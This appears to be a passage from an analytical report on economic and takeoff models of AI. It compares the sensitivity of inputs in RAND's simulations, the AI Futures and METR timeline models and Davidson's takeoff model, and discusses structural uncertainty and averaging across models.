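RAND compared an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace them in production and research. It ran its model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045. It chose the inputs for each run by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equally likely slices and draws from every slice, so a limited number of runs covers the ranges evenly.

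With AI agents, growth averages 5.8 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent when AI only assists and 1.8 percent without AI. GDP in 2045 is on average 3.7 times its no-AI level. The median run grows 4.6 percent a year, which implies GDP only about 1.7 times the no-AI level, so a minority of very fast runs accounts for much of the average.

To rank the inputs, RAND trained a statistical model to predict each run's result, then shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The number of AI workers that a unit of computing can support mattered most. The share of GDP invested in computing and the productivity of AI researchers also mattered a lot, while the other inputs mattered much less.

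| Input | Range | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers per unit of computing | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Share of GDP invested in computing | 0.3% to 10% | 33 |
| Research output of an AI worker, relative to a person | 1 to 20 | 20 |
| Production output of an AI worker, relative to a person | 1 to 10 | 10 |

The three most important inputs also have the three widest ranges, in the same order, so their rank may mostly reflect how uncertain they are. (RAND's text gives the third range as 1 to 10, which would tie it with the fourth.) RAND varied another input, which describes whether AI researchers make new ideas harder or easier to find, only between −0.03 and 0.03. That narrow range limited the input's importance, even though a change of just 0.01 can move the growth difference by one to three percentage points.

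The ranking leaves out the price of computing because RAND fixed its decline at 15 percent a year. At that rate, computing becomes 26 times cheaper by 2045. If calculation per dollar instead grew 37 percent a year, computing would become about 540 times cheaper. Changing only the rate wouldn't test this faster decline properly, because RAND also stops the price from falling below 1 percent of its 2025 level. The price would reach that floor in less than 15 years, so computing in 2045 would be only about four times cheaper than in RAND's runs.

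RAND also fixed capital's weight at 0.35 and assumed that AI agents are perfect substitutes for human workers. Unautomated tasks therefore never limit output in its model. If AI could do only 30 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, RAND's most important input would hardly affect output once AI workers were plentiful.

### Forecasts of AI capability

*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will be able to take over all coding at a leading AI company and how soon it will then surpass people at research and other cognitive work. The model does not forecast GDP, but its dates matter for growth projections because they affect when AI could speed up its own improvement.

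The model extends METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete. Its most influential input describes whether each doubling of task length is easier to achieve than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this input alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

The effect depends on how fast task lengths are doubling now. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, found that assuming steady doublings instead of ever faster ones moved his date from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems, steady doublings gave a date of 2030. By comparison, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that new measurements and other revisions in early 2026 moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028.

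Correlations matter here too. In 17 percent of all runs, AI research speeds itself up very rapidly once it is fully automated, with each doubling of its pace taking at most 0.7 times as long as the one before. The share is 35 percent among runs in which AI can replace expert programmers by 2027, partly because the developers linked progress in coding to progress in research skill. Kokotajlo is not sure that early automation should be correlated with rapid acceleration, because the world would have far more computing power if automation came later.

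The AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing and research staff as given, and leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, puts the chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of full coding automation at 60 percent, compared with the model's 43 percent, largely because of those omissions.

METR built a simpler version with 8 parameters instead of 33. Its median date for AI doing 99 percent of AI research is 2032. The two inputs that delay that date most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more effective compute it takes to automate additional work. Making improvements much harder to find moves the date only to 2034, and delaying it beyond 2036 generally requires both inputs to be unfavourable.

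METR reports that the other parameters have modest effects. But every run uses the same path for computing, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and the same starting rate for software progress, fivefold a year. The analysis therefore cannot show how much a chip shortage or slower software progress would matter. METR also draws most inputs independently, which probably makes very early and very late dates too rare.

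### The 2023 takeoff model

Davidson's model is older, but it includes more of the economy. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Davidson moved each input from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and ranked the most important:

1. The computing needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task.
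2. How much less computing AI needs to do the easiest 20 percent of tasks.
3. How much progress is lost when more researchers work in parallel.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
6. How strongly unautomated tasks hold back research.
7. How far longer calculation can replace training.

Hardware progress is not on the list. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents the results, calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis." Changing one input at a time would also miss interactions like the one in the opening example. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that human labour and total factor productivity follow paths set in advance, so AI in the model cannot speed up research outside computing.

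Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations that varied the inputs together. The median time from 20 to 100 percent automation was 2.9 years, compared with about 5 years in his best-guess run, so setting every input to its central value was a poor guide to the typical result. When he cut the median training requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 calculations, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. *Monte Carlo analysis* also gives a median of 2.4 years for world growth to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year, with a tenth of runs taking less than 0.7 years and a tenth more than 12.2.

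The second input on Davidson's list is the gap between the easiest 20 percent of tasks and the hardest. For a given training requirement, a wider gap makes the transition slower, but it also brings full automation sooner because AI starts helping with research earlier.

### A ranking for each outcome

The next table ranks inputs separately for three outcomes. P marks a published rerun of a model, C a calculation with the formulas given earlier, and J a judgement.

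| Rank | Wait for a thousandfold rise in AI labour | US GDP in 2030, above the no-AI path | Onset of hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software growth, 1.5- to 7.5-fold a year: 7.5 to 2.7 years (C) | Use of AI, 0.2 to 0.6: 12% to 43% (C) | AI's share of work in every field: never below 13%, about nine years at 20% (P) |
| 2 | Returns to software research, 0.8 to 1.8: 7.1 to 2.8 years (C) | Reach of AI, 0.2 to 0.5: 14% to 43% (C) | Elasticity between tasks, 1 to 0.5: feedback falls from 1.51 to 0.18 (C) |
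| 3 | Growth of spending, 0% to 100% a year: 6.5 to 3.9 years (C) | Capital supply elasticity, 1 to infinite: 21% to 43% (P) | Returns to software research, 0.8 to 1.8: never to three years (C) |
| 4 | Gradual limit on software, 50-fold to none: 7.8 to 5.6 years (C) | More automation and fewer new tasks: 24% to 43% (C) | Returns to hardware research, 5 to 0: required share of work rises from 13% to 39% (C) |
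| 5 | Growth of calculation per dollar, 27.5% to 49% a year: 5.9 to 5.2 years (C) | Log gain per task, 0.30 to 0.80: 31% to 43% (C) | Technology and capital accumulate half as fast: six to twelve years (C) |
| 6 | Elasticity between tasks: no effect unless it slows research (J) | Elasticity between tasks, 0.2 to 0.7: 41% to 46% (C) | Present growth of calculation per dollar: changes the date but not whether it happens (J) |

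The first column uses the timing example, which has a baseline of 5.6 years. Its second row assumes that AI does all software research.

The GDP column starts from the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues and assumes that displaced workers find other jobs immediately. Each calculated row changes only the inputs named in it. The published capital reruns assume that workers move between jobs slowly, so their row is only roughly comparable with the others. Use and reach affect GDP more than the gain on each task, because automated work requires extra capital even if automation saves little.

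The effects in the last column come from published work or calculations. Their order is a judgement, because a required share of work and a number of years have no common unit. The software row again assumes that AI does all software research, but now with a fixed number of chips. The elasticity row assumes that AI does 20 percent of the work in every field and that AI labour has grown tenfold. Growth is hyperbolic only while the feedback stays above 1.

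An assumption's rank depends on the starting point as well as the outcome being measured. The elasticity between tasks ranks last for its effect on GDP in 2030, when AI makes many tasks cheaper but none nearly free. But with unlimited AI labour on 30 percent of tasks, increasing the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the gain in the labour composite from 9 to 130 percent.

### Changing the structure of the model

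Uncertainty about which equations to use, called structural uncertainty, can matter more than any realistic change to the numbers in a given set of equations. In the timing example, AI labour grows about 490-fold in five years. Moving the hardware rate from the bottom to the top of its range changes that growth by a factor of 2.2. Letting AI do all software research, with returns of 1.2, raises the growth to about 3,800-fold and eventually makes AI labour infinite, which no fixed hardware rate can do on its own.

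Setting the elasticity of substitution to one is also a structural choice, because it removes the ceiling on output. In the opening example, a millionfold rise in AI labour raises output 63-fold when the elasticity is 1 but only 11-fold when it is 0.9. A modeller who uses a Cobb–Douglas function, which fixes the elasticity at one, or who varies the elasticity only between 0.2 and 0.7, cannot compare results with and without the ceiling.

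Current data give little help in choosing between such structures, because the structures produce similar results at first. When AI labour on 30 percent of tasks doubles, the labour composite rises by 18 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 23 percent if it is one. Errors in measuring output could easily hide that difference. If AI labour instead rises a millionfold, the composite is 44 times larger with an elasticity of one than with 0.5.

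When the AI Futures developers replaced their earlier model, they saw the effect of structural uncertainty, as changes to the equations moved the forecast more than changes to the inputs. With median inputs, the date at which AI could replace expert programmers became about five years later. The developers attribute about two of those years to a weaker effect from partly automated research, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error. They attribute another year to adding the computing that experiments need, about one to slower growth in computing and staff, and the last to other new estimates.

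A model's inputs can matter more than its structure, however. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* reports that Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. With newer data on computing and software, the same equations give a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

To test how the choice of equations affects the projections, a modeller can adjust each version of the model to match the same present-day growth rates, run every version with the same ranges of assumptions, and report the results separately. Otherwise, a difference in starting values can look like an effect of the equations.

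### Whether averaging across models helps

Averaging can help when models predict the same outcome but have different errors. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth and a forecast of 2.8 points by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. If both forecasts measure the same thing, their average of about 2 points is a reasonable summary.

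An average is much less useful when the models describe very different futures. AI Frontiers contrasts Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71 percent productivity gain over ten years with a scenario from Korinek in which GDP grows 18 percent a year. Even if both figures measured GDP growth, averaging the yearly rates would give 9 percent, and an economy 2.4 times as large after a decade. Averaging the two final levels of GDP instead would give an economy 3.1 times as large, and neither model predicts anything close to either result.

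Models may also share errors. *GATE* and Davidson's model use the same approach, based on comparisons with the human brain, to estimate how much computing full automation needs. If that estimate is wrong, averaging the two models won't remove the error. Agreement between the AI Futures Model and METR's model is also weak evidence, because METR designed its model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

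When a model allows infinite output, a modeller can average the probabilities of an event instead of levels of GDP. Suppose that growth passes 30 percent by 2045 in 60 percent of runs with research feedback and in 2 percent of runs without it. The combined probability is 14 percent if the feedback model has a weight of 20 percent, and 25 percent if it has a weight of 40 percent. This weight cannot be derived from the simulations, so the modeller has to state it and show each model's result alongside the combined figure.
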